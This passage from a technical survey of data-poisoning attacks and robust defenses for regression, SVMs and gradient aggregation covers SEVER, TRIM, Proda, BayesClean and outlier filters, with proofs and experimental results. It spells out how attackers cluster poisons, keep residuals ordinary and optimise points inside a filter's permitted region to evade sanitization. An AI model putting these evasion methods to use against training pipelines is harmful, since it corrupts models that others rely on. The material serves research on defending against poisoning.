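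Robust mean estimation applies to model training because most training methods repeatedly average the gradients of the examples, which show how each example would change the parameters. A robust mean of the gradients therefore gives a robust training step. However, running a filter at every step takes a lot of computation. In early trials for *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) found that few of those filtering steps removed anything, so they moved the filter to the end of training.

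Their algorithm, SEVER, trains a model in the usual way on all the data. It then computes the gradient of each example at the fitted parameters, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each example's score is its squared gradient along that direction. SEVER removes examples with a random threshold, as above, retrains on the rest, and repeats until the filter removes nothing. In their experiments, they simplified this by removing a fixed share of the examples in each of a fixed number of rounds.

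The guarantee rests on two conditions, which must hold at every parameter setting that training could reach. The gradients of the good examples must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average must lie within σ√ε of the true average gradient. Then, with a probability of at least 9/10, SEVER returns parameters at which the true average loss, the one on clean data, has a gradient no larger than

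$$\gamma+O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}),$$

where γ is the error of the ordinary training method. The reason is that each filtering step either removes at least as many bad examples as good ones on average, or shows that the poisoned gradient is already close to the true one. A small gradient means that the loss is nearly flat. For a convex loss, which has a single valley, this also puts the loss close to its minimum.

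The researchers tried SEVER on two real problems. The first was to predict the activity of drug candidates from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples. Their poison copied the overall relation between features and activity with the sign reversed, so that the two cancelled and the fitted model predicted zero for everything. With 10% poison, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Competing defenses, such as removing the examples with the largest loss, had errors between 1.51 and 2.33. Most of them did worse than no defense because they removed mainly good examples, which gave the remaining poison more weight. When the researchers tuned the poison against SEVER instead, SEVER's error remained small.

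The second problem was to recognize spam among emails from the Enron corporation, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. The poison came from an existing attack designed to get past outlier detectors, run with 96 settings. On clean data the classifier had an error of 3%. With 1% poison, or about 41 messages, SEVER's worst-case error was 7.34%, while the other defenses' worst-case errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

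At 3% poison, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53%. The increase came from six of the 48 attacks the researchers examined. In those six, the classifier labeled some of the poisoned messages correctly, so these messages had a gradient of zero and therefore a low score. SEVER could detect them only after it had removed the other poison and retrained. A third round of filtering brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4% or less. But the researchers added that round after seeing the attacks succeed, and a defender would not know in advance how many rounds to run.

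The results are better than the theory alone would predict. SEVER's theorem for linear regression requires about d⁵/ε² examples, which comes to 10¹⁵ for the drug data at 10% contamination, but the researchers had about 3,000. Although such requirements are probably far from tight, the theorem does not guarantee the good result on the drug data, which is an experimental finding.

### Where deep networks break the assumptions

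The most obvious mismatch is in the amount of data. Gradients in modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) dimensions. At 1% contamination, an estimator that requires d/ε examples would need about 100 billion.

Running a standard filter with too little data can be worse than having no defense. Anderson and Phillips tested one on 500 points in 500 dimensions, a tenth of them bad. The plain mean had an error of 2.47, and the filter had an error of 13.49. With as many dimensions as points, the largest variance in a clean sample is about 4 by chance alone, and the filter's threshold was 1.69. It went on deleting clean points until only a few remained. A threshold that allows for the sample size,

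$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+\frac{10}{\sqrt n}\right)^2,$$

brought the error down to 1.07, about what the clean points alone would give.

That repair still assumes that the analyst knows the covariance of the clean data, which is rarely true. Anderson and Phillips also took the vectors that four small language models produce for "field" in 400 sentences about farmland, and mixed in vectors for "field" meaning an area of study. The repaired filter failed badly on this mixture, and did worse than the plain mean even on the farmland vectors alone. A different filter, which scores points in many directions at once, nearly matched the mean of the clean vectors, but only with an extra rule that stopped it after it had removed twice the expected share of bad points. When the clean data formed three separate clusters, several of the new methods got much worse as contamination rose, possibly because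 they threw out one of the clusters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SEVER. It works best when the gradients of the good examples vary about equally in all directions, but real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest. The largest variance may then belong to honest data, and poison in a quieter direction can go unnoticed. For the same reason the outcome depends on the representation, the set of features in which the filter looks for outliers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a filter is only as good as the representation it works on, and that an attacker who knows the filter can try to hide there. (Backdoor defenses apply the same method to features inside a network.)

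Many deep networks are large enough to fit every training example, including the poisoned ones, and the gradients of all examples are then close to zero. After training, a filter like SEVER's would have little to score, much as it did with the hidden messages in the spam test. The guarantee is also weaker for deep networks, because their loss has many points where the gradient is zero and not all of them are good solutions.

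Computing time used to be another obstacle, because earlier filters with dimension-free guarantees take time proportional to at least d². In practice, defenders therefore split each gradient into small blocks and filtered the blocks separately. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that an attacker can do near-maximal damage in every block, which brings back the √d growth in the error. When the attacker controlled a fifth of the gradients, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10% in several cases.

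Lee, Kolluri and colleagues largely removed this obstacle in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025). Their filter, RandEigen, uses a fast randomized method to find the direction of greatest variance, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gradients. It stops filtering when the variance stops falling, rather than at a fixed threshold, so the defender doesn't need to know the clean covariance in advance. It stopped all ten attacks they tried, most of them in federated learning, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

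RandEigen's guarantee holds only if the contamination share is below 1/12 and the clean gradients are stable, meaning that leaving out any small part of them barely changes their average. The guarantee also covers only the size of the shift in each training step. Lee and colleagues note that an attack might achieve its goal while biasing each step very little, and they leave such attacks out of scope.

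## Do robust losses and trimming protect a regression?

A regression predicts a number, such as a house price, from a set of inputs. Gradient filters like SEVER can protect one, but simpler methods look only at residuals, the gaps between the recorded responses and the model's predictions. A robust loss such as Huber's limits how much a large residual can affect the fit, and trimming discards the examples with the largest residuals. Both methods handle extreme responses well, but an attacker can get around them with extreme inputs, or with poisoned examples whose residuals are no larger than those of clean data.

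### Wild responses and extreme inputs

Take a line through the origin, so that the model predicts βx for an input x. Huber regression chooses the slope β that solves

$$\sum_i x_i\,\psi(y_i-\beta x_i)=0,$$

where $y_i$ is the response recorded for input $x_i$, and ψ is Huber's function with its cap at ±k. Each example therefore pulls on the slope with a strength equal to its input times its capped residual. Nothing caps the input.

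Suppose the honest inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the responses are 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8 and 10.1, and k is 0.5. An attacker adds one point.

| Data | Least-squares slope | Huber slope |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest points | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Plus a wild response: input 3, response 60 | 4.53 | 2.03 |
| Plus an extreme input: input 100, response 0 | 0.011 | 0.0008 |

Huber's loss nearly eliminates the effect of the wild response, but it does even worse than least squares against the extreme input. The bad point can pull on the line with a strength of up to 100 × 0.5 = 50, while the five honest points together can pull with at most 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the line has to pass close to the bad point. Any input above 15, the sum of the honest inputs, has this effect, and the attacker can then choose the slope by choosing the response. With more honest data, the attacker just needs a larger input, so Huber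 regression has a breakdown point of zero in large samples if attackers can choose the inputs freely.

In this example, the defender could reject inputs outside the range 1 to 5. A range check is weaker when each point has many inputs, because a point can be extreme overall while each input is within its accepted range, as with the poison at (1, 1, …, 1) in 10,000 dimensions.

### When only the responses are corrupt

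Sometimes the attacker can't change the inputs, as when an analyst chooses the items and asks strangers to rate them. How well Huber's loss then protects the regression depends on whether a false response can be related to its input.

If it can't, the loss is remarkably robust. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, let an adversary choose the errors in all the responses before the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Honest responses are those with an error of at most 1, and the rest can be off by any amount. With d inputs, n examples and a contamination share ε, the squared error of the Huber estimate is at most a constant times

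$$\frac{d}{(1-\varepsilon)^2\,n},$$

provided that n is at least a constant times d/(1−ε)². The error goes to zero as the data grow, even if 90% of the responses are bad. Having 90% bad responses costs about 100 times as much data as having none.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. A bad response pulls on the slope with strength at most k times the size of its input. Since the input is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever the error in the response, the bad pulls mostly cancel, and their sum grows only like √n. When the slope is wrong, the (1−ε)n honest examples all pull the same way, with total strength proportional to (1−ε)n times the error in the slope. The two pulls balance when that error is about 1/((1−ε)√n), which matches the formula with d = 1.

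The cancellation fails if a few examples dominate the inputs. For inputs that are not normally distributed, d'Orsi and colleagues therefore assume that no small group of examples accounts for more than 90% of the length of any combination of the input columns. They also show that some such condition is necessary. In the small regression above, the single input of 100 accounts for 99.7% of the length.

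Fast algorithms may need more examples even in this favorable setting. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) considers honest responses that have no error. About d/(1−ε) examples are enough in principle, but the best known fast algorithms need about d/(1−ε)². When 99% of responses are bad, these amount to about 100d and 10,000d examples. The paper proves that fast statistical query algorithms cannot avoid the squared dependence on 1−ε.

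These papers use "oblivious" more narrowly than the contamination models described earlier, which let an oblivious adversary choose any joint distribution of inputs and responses in advance. They also require the errors to be unrelated to the inputs, a condition an attacker is unlikely to meet. For example, someone who wants to flatten an upward-sloping regression line will report low values for large inputs and high values for small ones, so the errors depend on the inputs.

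Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, allow this. Their inputs are clean and normal, but a share ε of the responses comes from a distribution that can depend on the input. With p inputs and honest noise of standard deviation σ, median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, has an error of about

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac pn}+\varepsilon\right).$$

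The second term doesn't shrink however much data arrives. The best possible method does better, with an error of about

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac pn}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon^2/p+e)}}\right).$$

The method does better by relying on examples with large inputs, where a given error in the response changes the slope less. With a single input variable, the analyst can discard every example whose input is smaller than some threshold and run median regression on the rest. With many input variables, nearly all examples have inputs of about the same length, so the method has to pick out the large inputs separately in every direction, which takes too long to compute.

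The gain is also small. With 10% bad responses, 100 inputs and a million examples, the contamination term falls from 0.1σ to about 0.047σ, ignoring constants. A million times more data would only halve it again. Even this gain seems unachievable in practice, because Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no fast statistical query algorithm can reduce the error below a constant times εσ. Median regression is therefore about as good as a practical method can be in this setting.

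| What the attacker controls | Best possible error at a fixed share ε, unlimited data | Error of Huber or median regression |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, with errors unrelated to the inputs | zero, even if most are bad | zero |
| Responses, with errors that can depend on the inputs | zero, but approached extremely slowly | about εσ |
| Responses, and the choice of which ones to corrupt | about εσ | about εσ |
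| Inputs and responses | about εσ | unlimited |

The last row assumes that ε is well below one half. It describes most data poisoning, because an attacker who adds a whole record chooses its inputs too.

### TRIM: fit, discard, refit

TRIM, a defense by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, is meant for attackers who control both. The defender has N examples and assumes that n of them are honest. The algorithm goes as follows:

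1. Pick n examples at random and fit a regression to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N examples under this fit.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest residuals and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average loss on the kept examples stops falling.

The loss can't rise from one round to the next, and there are only finitely many ways to choose n examples, so the process always ends. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

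The guarantee concerns the best possible choice of n examples and a fit to them. Let L be the average loss of an ordinary regression on the honest data alone. The honest examples are themselves one possible choice, so the best choice has a loss of at most L. If there are p poisons, at least n−p of the kept examples are honest, and their total squared error is at most nL. Their average squared error is therefore at most

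$$\frac{n}{n-p}\,L.$$

With 20 poisons for every 100 honest examples, the bound is 1.25L. It requires no assumptions about the data or the poisons, but it doesn't cover the discarded honest examples, which can number up to p, and TRIM may not find the best set of examples to keep.

TRIM can fail to remove the bad point in the small regression. When TRIM is set to keep five of the six points, it finds the right slope only if its random start leaves out the bad point, the one with the extreme input, which happens one time in six. Otherwise the first line runs close to the bad point, the honest point at input 5 has the largest residual, and TRIM discards that point instead. It then settles on a slope of 0.006. Running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss would solve the problem here.

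Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on predictions of house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with all inputs and responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their strongest attack adjusts the poisoned points' inputs and responses step by step to raise the error of the retrained model. With 20% poison, it changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half the patients.

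On the house prices, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, by 60. Huber's loss increased the error by a factor of 3.28 compared with no defense. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and rejects those that leave too many outliers, had 4.66 times the clean error. TRIM stayed within 1% of the clean error on all three datasets.

Jagielski and colleagues say Huber failed because the poisons resembled honest data. Extreme inputs may also have contributed. The house data have 81 features, which become 275 after each category gets its own zero-or-one column. An honest record therefore has at most 81 nonzero inputs, but the attacker could set all 275 to 1 without leaving the allowed range.

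The attacker in these experiments aimed to damage a model with no defense, and so had no reason to keep the poisoned points' residuals small. The results therefore don't show how well TRIM would work against an attacker who knows about the defense.

### Knowing how much to discard

TRIM also requires the number of poisons as an input. If the defender's guess is too low, some poisons stay in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM discards clean examples. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, suggest assuming a contamination share of 20% when it is unknown. Their defense, Proda, also requires the share but depends less on a good starting point. It draws many small groups of examples at random, enough that at least one group is almost certainly free of poison. It fits a line to each group, collects the n examples closest to each line, refits, and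 keeps the fit with the lowest error.

If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, a random group of g examples is clean, meaning it contains no poisoned examples, with probability (1−ε)^g. At a share of 20%, groups of five are clean about a third of the time, so 29 groups bring the chance of having no clean one below 1 in 100,000. With groups of 50, reaching the same chance takes about 800,000 groups. Wen and colleagues state that a group needs at least one more example than there are inputs. Proda would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁷ groups for the 275 inputs of the house data. Wen and colleagues tested the defense with only three to eight inputs per dataset.

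The Proda paper notes that TRIM could take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, and presents Proda as faster. But TRIM finishes quickly in practice, while Proda's running time grows exponentially with the number of input features on every dataset. The paper also compares the defenses by their error on the examples each one kept, so a method that keeps the smallest residuals will score well even if it predicts new data poorly.

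### Poisons with ordinary residuals

The simplest regression has no inputs and fits a single constant. Suppose the honest responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker contributes 20% of a large dataset, all with responses of exactly 1. A response of 1 is not an outlier, since 32% of the honest responses are further from the mean.

| Method | Fitted constant (true value 0) |
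|---|---|
| No defense | 0.20 |
| Huber's loss, k = 1.5 | 0.22 |
| TRIM, told that 20% are bad | 0.44 |
| TRIM, told that 40% are bad | 0.70 |

TRIM more than doubles the damage, even when given the exact share of poisoned points. The first fit is near 0.2, so low honest responses have larger residuals than high ones, and TRIM discards more of them. This raises the fitted constant, which makes TRIM discard still more low responses in the next round. It finally keeps every response between −0.82 and 1.70, including every poisoned point.

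Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, turned this weakness into a general attack. The attacker chooses poisons that maximize

$$w\times\text{damage}-(1-w)\times\text{risk of detection},$$

where damage is the retrained model's error on clean data, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about damage. To estimate the risk, the attacker draws two copies of the clean regression line, one raised and one lowered by a standard deviation of the honest residuals, and multiplies the poisons' average squared distances from the two. The risk is zero if all the poisons lie on one of these copies, like the responses of 1 above. Both terms are rescaled so that neither swamps the other.

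The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defense. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with 253 to 9,868 training examples, 13 to 88 inputs, and up to 45% poison. They measured each defense by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers the error on new data compared with no defense. A negative gain means the defense made the model worse.

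When the attacker cared only about damage (w = 1), the poisoned points were obvious outliers, yet some defenses helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and did harm above that. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth (w = 0.1), most of the defenses did harm. Huber's loss did poorly on every dataset except appliances. TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly worked well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. The defenses generally did worse still on small neural networks trained on the loan and heart disease data.

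The attack became stealthier as it put less weight on damage, but it also raised the error of an undefended model less. In the example with a constant, poisoned points at 1 move the undefended fit by exactly the contamination share, so 1% poison would move it by only 0.01. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that large shares are realistic when data come from fleets of sensors, because devices from the same supplier tend to have the same security flaws. This argument is much weaker for data scraped from the web, where the attacker may control only 0.01% of the data.

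Their settings also put the older defenses at a disadvantage. TRIM, SEVER and Proda had to discard 40% of the data whatever the actual share of poison, which probably explains some of the negative gains. Proda used groups of five, well below the minimum that Wen and colleagues give for datasets with 13 or more inputs, because larger groups would have taken too long. But a defender who doesn't know the share of poison has to guess it, and in a separate artificial example TRIM failed above about 24% poison even when given the exact amount.

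### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues responded with their own defense, BayesClean, which needs neither the contamination share nor a trusted clean dataset. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation that reflects the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the model. It then discards examples whose responses lie too many standard deviations from the prediction. The number discarded depends on the data, and poison that doesn't fit the line widens the range of responses it accepts.

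In most tests, BayesClean was about as good as the other defenses at low shares of poison and better than most of them above 20–30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, which does use a small trusted dataset, also did well, except on the Boston house-price data.

In these tests, BayesClean accepted only examples within half a standard deviation of the prediction. With normal noise, 62% of honest examples fall outside that band. In the example with a constant, BayesClean would discard every poisoned response at 1 and still give an estimate of 0.18, hardly better than the 0.20 without a defense, because the honest responses it keeps are those near the first, poisoned estimate.

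Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knows about it. In the example, such an attacker could move the poisons from 1 to 0.57, just inside the band. BayesClean would then keep all of them while discarding most of the honest responses, and the estimate would rise to 0.30. With no defense, the same poisons would move the estimate to only 0.11.

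## Can poisons that look normal pass outlier removal?

The poisons that defeated the regression defenses had ordinary residuals, but outlier removal, also called data sanitization, can use more than residuals. The defender deletes training examples that look unusual by some statistical test and trains on the rest. Attackers who plan for the test can still get past it. On some datasets they need only 3% poison to multiply a classifier's error, while on others the error barely rises.

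### Five ways to score an example

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Compute statistics of the training data, such as the average of each class.
2. Use them to give every example an anomaly score.
3. Delete the highest-scoring examples in each class.
4. Train on the rest.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five outlier scores, each time removing the 5% of points in each class that scored highest.

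| Score | An example looks suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Centroid distance | it is far from its centroid, the average of its class |
| Slab | it is far from its centroid along the line that joins the two centroids |
| Loss | a model trained on all the data fits it badly |
| SVD residual | much of it lies outside the main directions in which the data extend |
| Nearest neighbors | its fifth-nearest neighbor is far away |

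The argument for outlier filters is that a poison resembling the clean data should do little harm, and that the filter should catch any poison different enough to do damage.

### A limit on the damage

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do. They treat poisoning as a game in which n clean examples are drawn at random, and an attacker who sees them and knows the defender's algorithm adds εn poisoned ones. The defender then deletes everything outside a permitted region F and trains on the rest. Both papers count poison relative to the clean data, so their 30% is 23% of the combined training set, and their 3% is 2.9%.

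The model is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. For an example x with label y = ±1 and weights θ, the hinge loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta\cdot x).$$

A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is also an upper limit on the error rate.

The argument for the limit starts from the average loss on the clean training data, which is close to the test loss if the dataset is large and the model doesn't overfit. Losses are never negative, so including the poisons can only raise the total. The defender's model minimizes that total. The worst test loss is therefore at most about

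$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}\,\cup\,D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $D_p$ is the set of poisons. Here the attacker moves first and the defender responds. If the defender had to fix a model first, the attacker could do at least as well, and would put every poison on the one permitted point that the model fits worst. So for any θ at all,

$$M\le U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

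The limit depends on the highest loss of any point the filter admits. If no admitted point has a loss above 2, then 3% poison adds at most 0.06 to the clean loss. If the filter admits points with a loss of 20, the same amount of poison can add 0.6.

Steinhardt and colleagues' search for the θ with the lowest limit also produces an attack. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst permitted point for the current model, records it as a poison, and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on that point and the clean data. After εn rounds, the recorded points are the attack.

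This attack is close to the best possible one. Let $f_t(\theta)$ be the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the point recorded in round t. Averaged over all the rounds, $f_t$ is the total loss on the clean data and the recorded poisons together. The lowest average that any single model can achieve is therefore the loss that the defender ends up with after training on this attack. The models used during the search had an average loss of at least U*, the lowest limit found. The gap between these two averages is the search's average regret, which standard algorithms drive to zero as the rounds go on. Hence

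$$U^*-\frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}\;\le\;\text{loss under this attack}\;\le\;M\;\le\;U^*.$$

The proof requires a convex loss and a region F that the poisons cannot change. The limit on test loss is approximate because it assumes that deleting clean outliers barely affects the model. Since the calculation uses clean data, it can help someone design a filter, but it cannot guarantee the safety of a model whose training data may already contain poison.

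### When the attacker can move the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (13,007 handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (1,800 pictures of dogs and fish). They first gave the defender the true centroids, which no real defender knows. With a filter that combined centroid distance and the slab, none of their attacks raised the error above 4% on either dataset, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

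A real defender has to compute the centroids from the poisoned data. With the same 30% poison, the error then rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. On MNIST-1-7, the attack puts nearly all the poisons at one spot in one class. If the two classes are equally large, the poisons make up 37.5% of that class and move its centroid 37.5% of the way toward them. The line between the centroids rotates, and the slab rotates with it, until the filter admits points far on the wrong side of the other class. With 5% poison or less, the centroids move much less, and MNIST-1-7 remained safe.

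A robust estimate of the centroids could prevent this, but at best it would give the defender the true centroids, which are not always enough. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 movie reviews, which the classifier labels favorable or unfavorable using counts of 89,527 different words. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the filter used the true centroids.

The difference comes from how far from its centroid the filter lets a point lie. Every word adds some variation to a review's distance from its centroid, including the thousands that have nothing to do with whether the review is favorable. The filter's radius must be large enough to keep clean reviews, but the irrelevant words don't move the two centroids further apart. An attacker can then place poison at the full radius in one harmful direction, just as poison at an ordinary distance did so much damage in 10,000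 dimensions. The slab restricts points only along the line between the centroids, and the classifier's weights need not point that way.

### Clustering the poisons

Koh and colleagues limited their attacker to 3% poisoned data, because real attackers may control only a small part of the data. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test examples and the defender's training method, but must prepare one set of poisons that gets past each of the five filters.

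They started with the filters that a few points can mislead. An isolated poison is far from its neighbors, but six copies at the same spot each have five neighbors at distance zero, so a filter that measures distance to the five nearest neighbors keeps them. Clustering also helps poisons pass the SVD filter, because a large cluster can determine one of the data's main directions. It helps them pass the loss filter too, since fitting a cluster lowers a model's total loss more than fitting one stray point.

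An attacker can cluster poisons without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two distinct points, one per class, can replace any set of poisons against an SVM or a logistic regression, provided that the permitted region for each class is convex. For an SVM, this works because poisons affect training only through the sum of their gradients. The hinge loss has gradient −yx wherever it is positive, so several poisons in one class have the same effect as equally many copies of their average. In a convex region, the average of permitted points is also permitted. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

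SEVER is a better match for poisons that act together, but Koh and colleagues left an attack on it to future work.

### Optimizing inside the filter

Because 3% poison can barely move the centroids, clustering the poisoned points doesn't help them pass the centroid-distance and slab filters. However, it also lets the attacker work out in advance which points those filters will accept and search among them for the most harmful ones.

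This optimization problem is hard because the poisons affect the test loss only through the model the defender trains on them. To evaluate a change to a poison, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change. Koh and colleagues found three ways around this.

The influence attack moves the poisons step by step in the direction that raises the test loss. Whenever a poison leaves the permitted region, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. To find the direction, it uses the rate at which the trained weights change as a poison at x moves,

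$$-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is the slope of the influence curve, so the attacker is using the main tool of robust statistics to find the most damaging position.

The KKT attack takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the minimum of an optimization problem. The attacker first picks a "decoy", a model with a high test error that still fits the clean training data fairly well. One way to get a decoy is to train on the clean data plus copies of hard test examples with their labels reversed. The attacker then looks for poisons that would make the defender's training end at the decoy. Training ends where all the gradients cancel, which for an SVM means

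$$\varepsilon_+x_+-\varepsilon_-x_-=g+\lambda\theta.$$

Here $x_+$ and $x_-$ are the two poison positions, $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison at each, g is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy θ, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Once the attacker fixes the amounts, finding the positions is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The equation also implies that if a filter permits no point longer than r, 3% poison can cancel a pull of at most 0.03r.

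The min-max attack reuses the 2017 search but considers only points that have a low loss under a decoy model. The 2017 version kept choosing points with a high loss, which the loss filter then deleted. If the new attack succeeds, the trained model resembles the decoy, so the poisons have a low loss under the trained model too and the loss filter keeps them.

Poisoning text takes extra care because word counts must be whole numbers. Randomly rounding a poison's counts up or down tends to push it further from its centroid, possibly beyond the filter's radius. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the expected distance after rounding, and added two or three copies of each rounded poison to keep the clusters tight.

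They tested the attacks on IMDB and on the Enron spam data, where 3% poison is about 124 messages. The table shows the test error under whichever filter protected the model best.

| Attack, 3% poison | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
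| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The nearest-neighbor and SVD filters made no difference to these results. The centroid-distance filter mattered most, because without it the attacker could place a poison arbitrarily far away. These poisons can pass an automatic test, but a person reading one might see a list of words that doesn't form a sentence.

### Regularization can help the attacker

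Stronger regularization generally increased the error from poisons that passed the centroid-distance filter, even though it reduces the effect that any one example can have on the model. Regularization adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, here λ‖θ‖²/2. Koh and colleagues designed poisons for λ = 0.09 and then varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. The filter's scores don't depend on the model, so the same poisons got through each time, and the extra error came from training. A heavily penalized model has less freedom to fit the poisons and the clean data at once, so it fits the clean data worse.

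The loss filter sometimes worked better with a larger λ, because the changed model no longer fitted some of the poisons. The min-max attack, whose poisons had a wider safety margin, at first did more damage there as well.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, were more favorable to regularization. They let the defender choose the regularization strength λ using a small trusted dataset, and designed the attack to account for that choice. The chosen λ rose as they added poison, and it reduced the damage in both logistic regression and neural networks. A fixed λ did worse, because a high value lowered accuracy when there was no attack and a low one left the model vulnerable. They caution that the two studies' results are not directly comparable because the threat models differ. Both results fit the view that regularization helps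 a defender who can tune it on trusted data, and can make things worse for one who can't.

### Where the filters hold

Earlier attacks mostly failed against the filters. Adding test examples with their labels reversed raised the Enron error by only 2 percentage points with 3% poison, even when centroid distance was the only defense. An older gradient attack couldn't push the error above 10%, even after Koh and colleagues modified it to stay inside the permitted region. The new attacks depended on knowing the defender's model. When the defender used a different loss function, or trained with a single pass over the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

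The dataset matters even more. The influence attack had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7 but raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues could only guess why. Suya, Zhang and colleagues have since explained much of the difference in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). They ran the best available attacks on undefended linear SVMs, and 3% poison raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 on Enron.

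Two ratios, both measured along the direction of the classifier's weights, largely accounted for the difference. The gap between the classes divided by the spread within each class was 6.25 for MNIST-1-7 and 1.18 for Enron. The gap divided by the width of the region where the attacker may place poisons was 0.23 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.01 for Enron, so on Enron that region was about 100 times as wide as the gap.

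Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly for a model with one feature, whose weight can only be +1 or −1. For two equally common classes centered at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, a clean classifier misjudges 2.28% of new examples. The best attack places mislabeled poisons at −u and u, the ends of the permitted range. Each poison has a loss of 1 + u unless the classifier reverses its weight. Reversing adds about 2.92 to the average loss on clean data, so it lowers the total loss only if ε(1 + u) exceeds 2.92, where ε is the poison fraction. With 3% poison, this happens once u is greater than about 96, and the error jumps to 97.7%. Below that point, the best attack only shifts the boundary a little, and the error rises to 2.36%.

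At the threshold, the gap between the classes is about 2% of the permitted width. Enron's ratio of 1% is below that and MNIST-1-7's 23% is far above it, although neither dataset satisfies the model's assumptions. On this view, a filter helps by narrowing the width available to the attacker. Suya and colleagues tested this on Enron with the centroid-distance and slab filters together. The ratio rose from 1% to 11%, but the attack still pushed the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without a filter.

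### Better filters and their limits

The clustering trick works against a filter that checks only whether an example has close neighbors. A defender can instead use DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that links points in dense regions into clusters, and keep only the largest cluster in each class. A tight group of poisons far from the clean data forms its own small cluster, so the defender deletes it.

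Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this defense removes every poison and no clean data if the clean data fill a connected region densely enough and every poison is at least some distance δ outside it. The amount of clean data required depends on the intrinsic dimension ρ, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, rather than on the number of features. If the region is Δ across, the requirement includes a factor of (Δ/δ)^{2ρ}. With Δ/δ = 10, that factor is 10,000 for ρ = 2 and 10²⁰ for ρ = 10. Ding and colleagues consider the bound overly conservative, since a defense can work well without removing every poison.

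They tested DBSCAN against the min-max attack on three real datasets, with 16 to 112 features and 4% to 10% poison. DBSCAN kept accuracy considerably higher than the other defenses. In similar tests on artificial data, the loss and nearest-neighbor filters identified hardly any of the poisons. However, the defender had to know the number of poisons to set DBSCAN's radius, and Koh and colleagues had designed the attack to pass other filters. An attacker who expected DBSCAN could put poisons close to the edge of the clean data, where the theorem doesn't apply, or try to build a chain of small clusters leading out from it.

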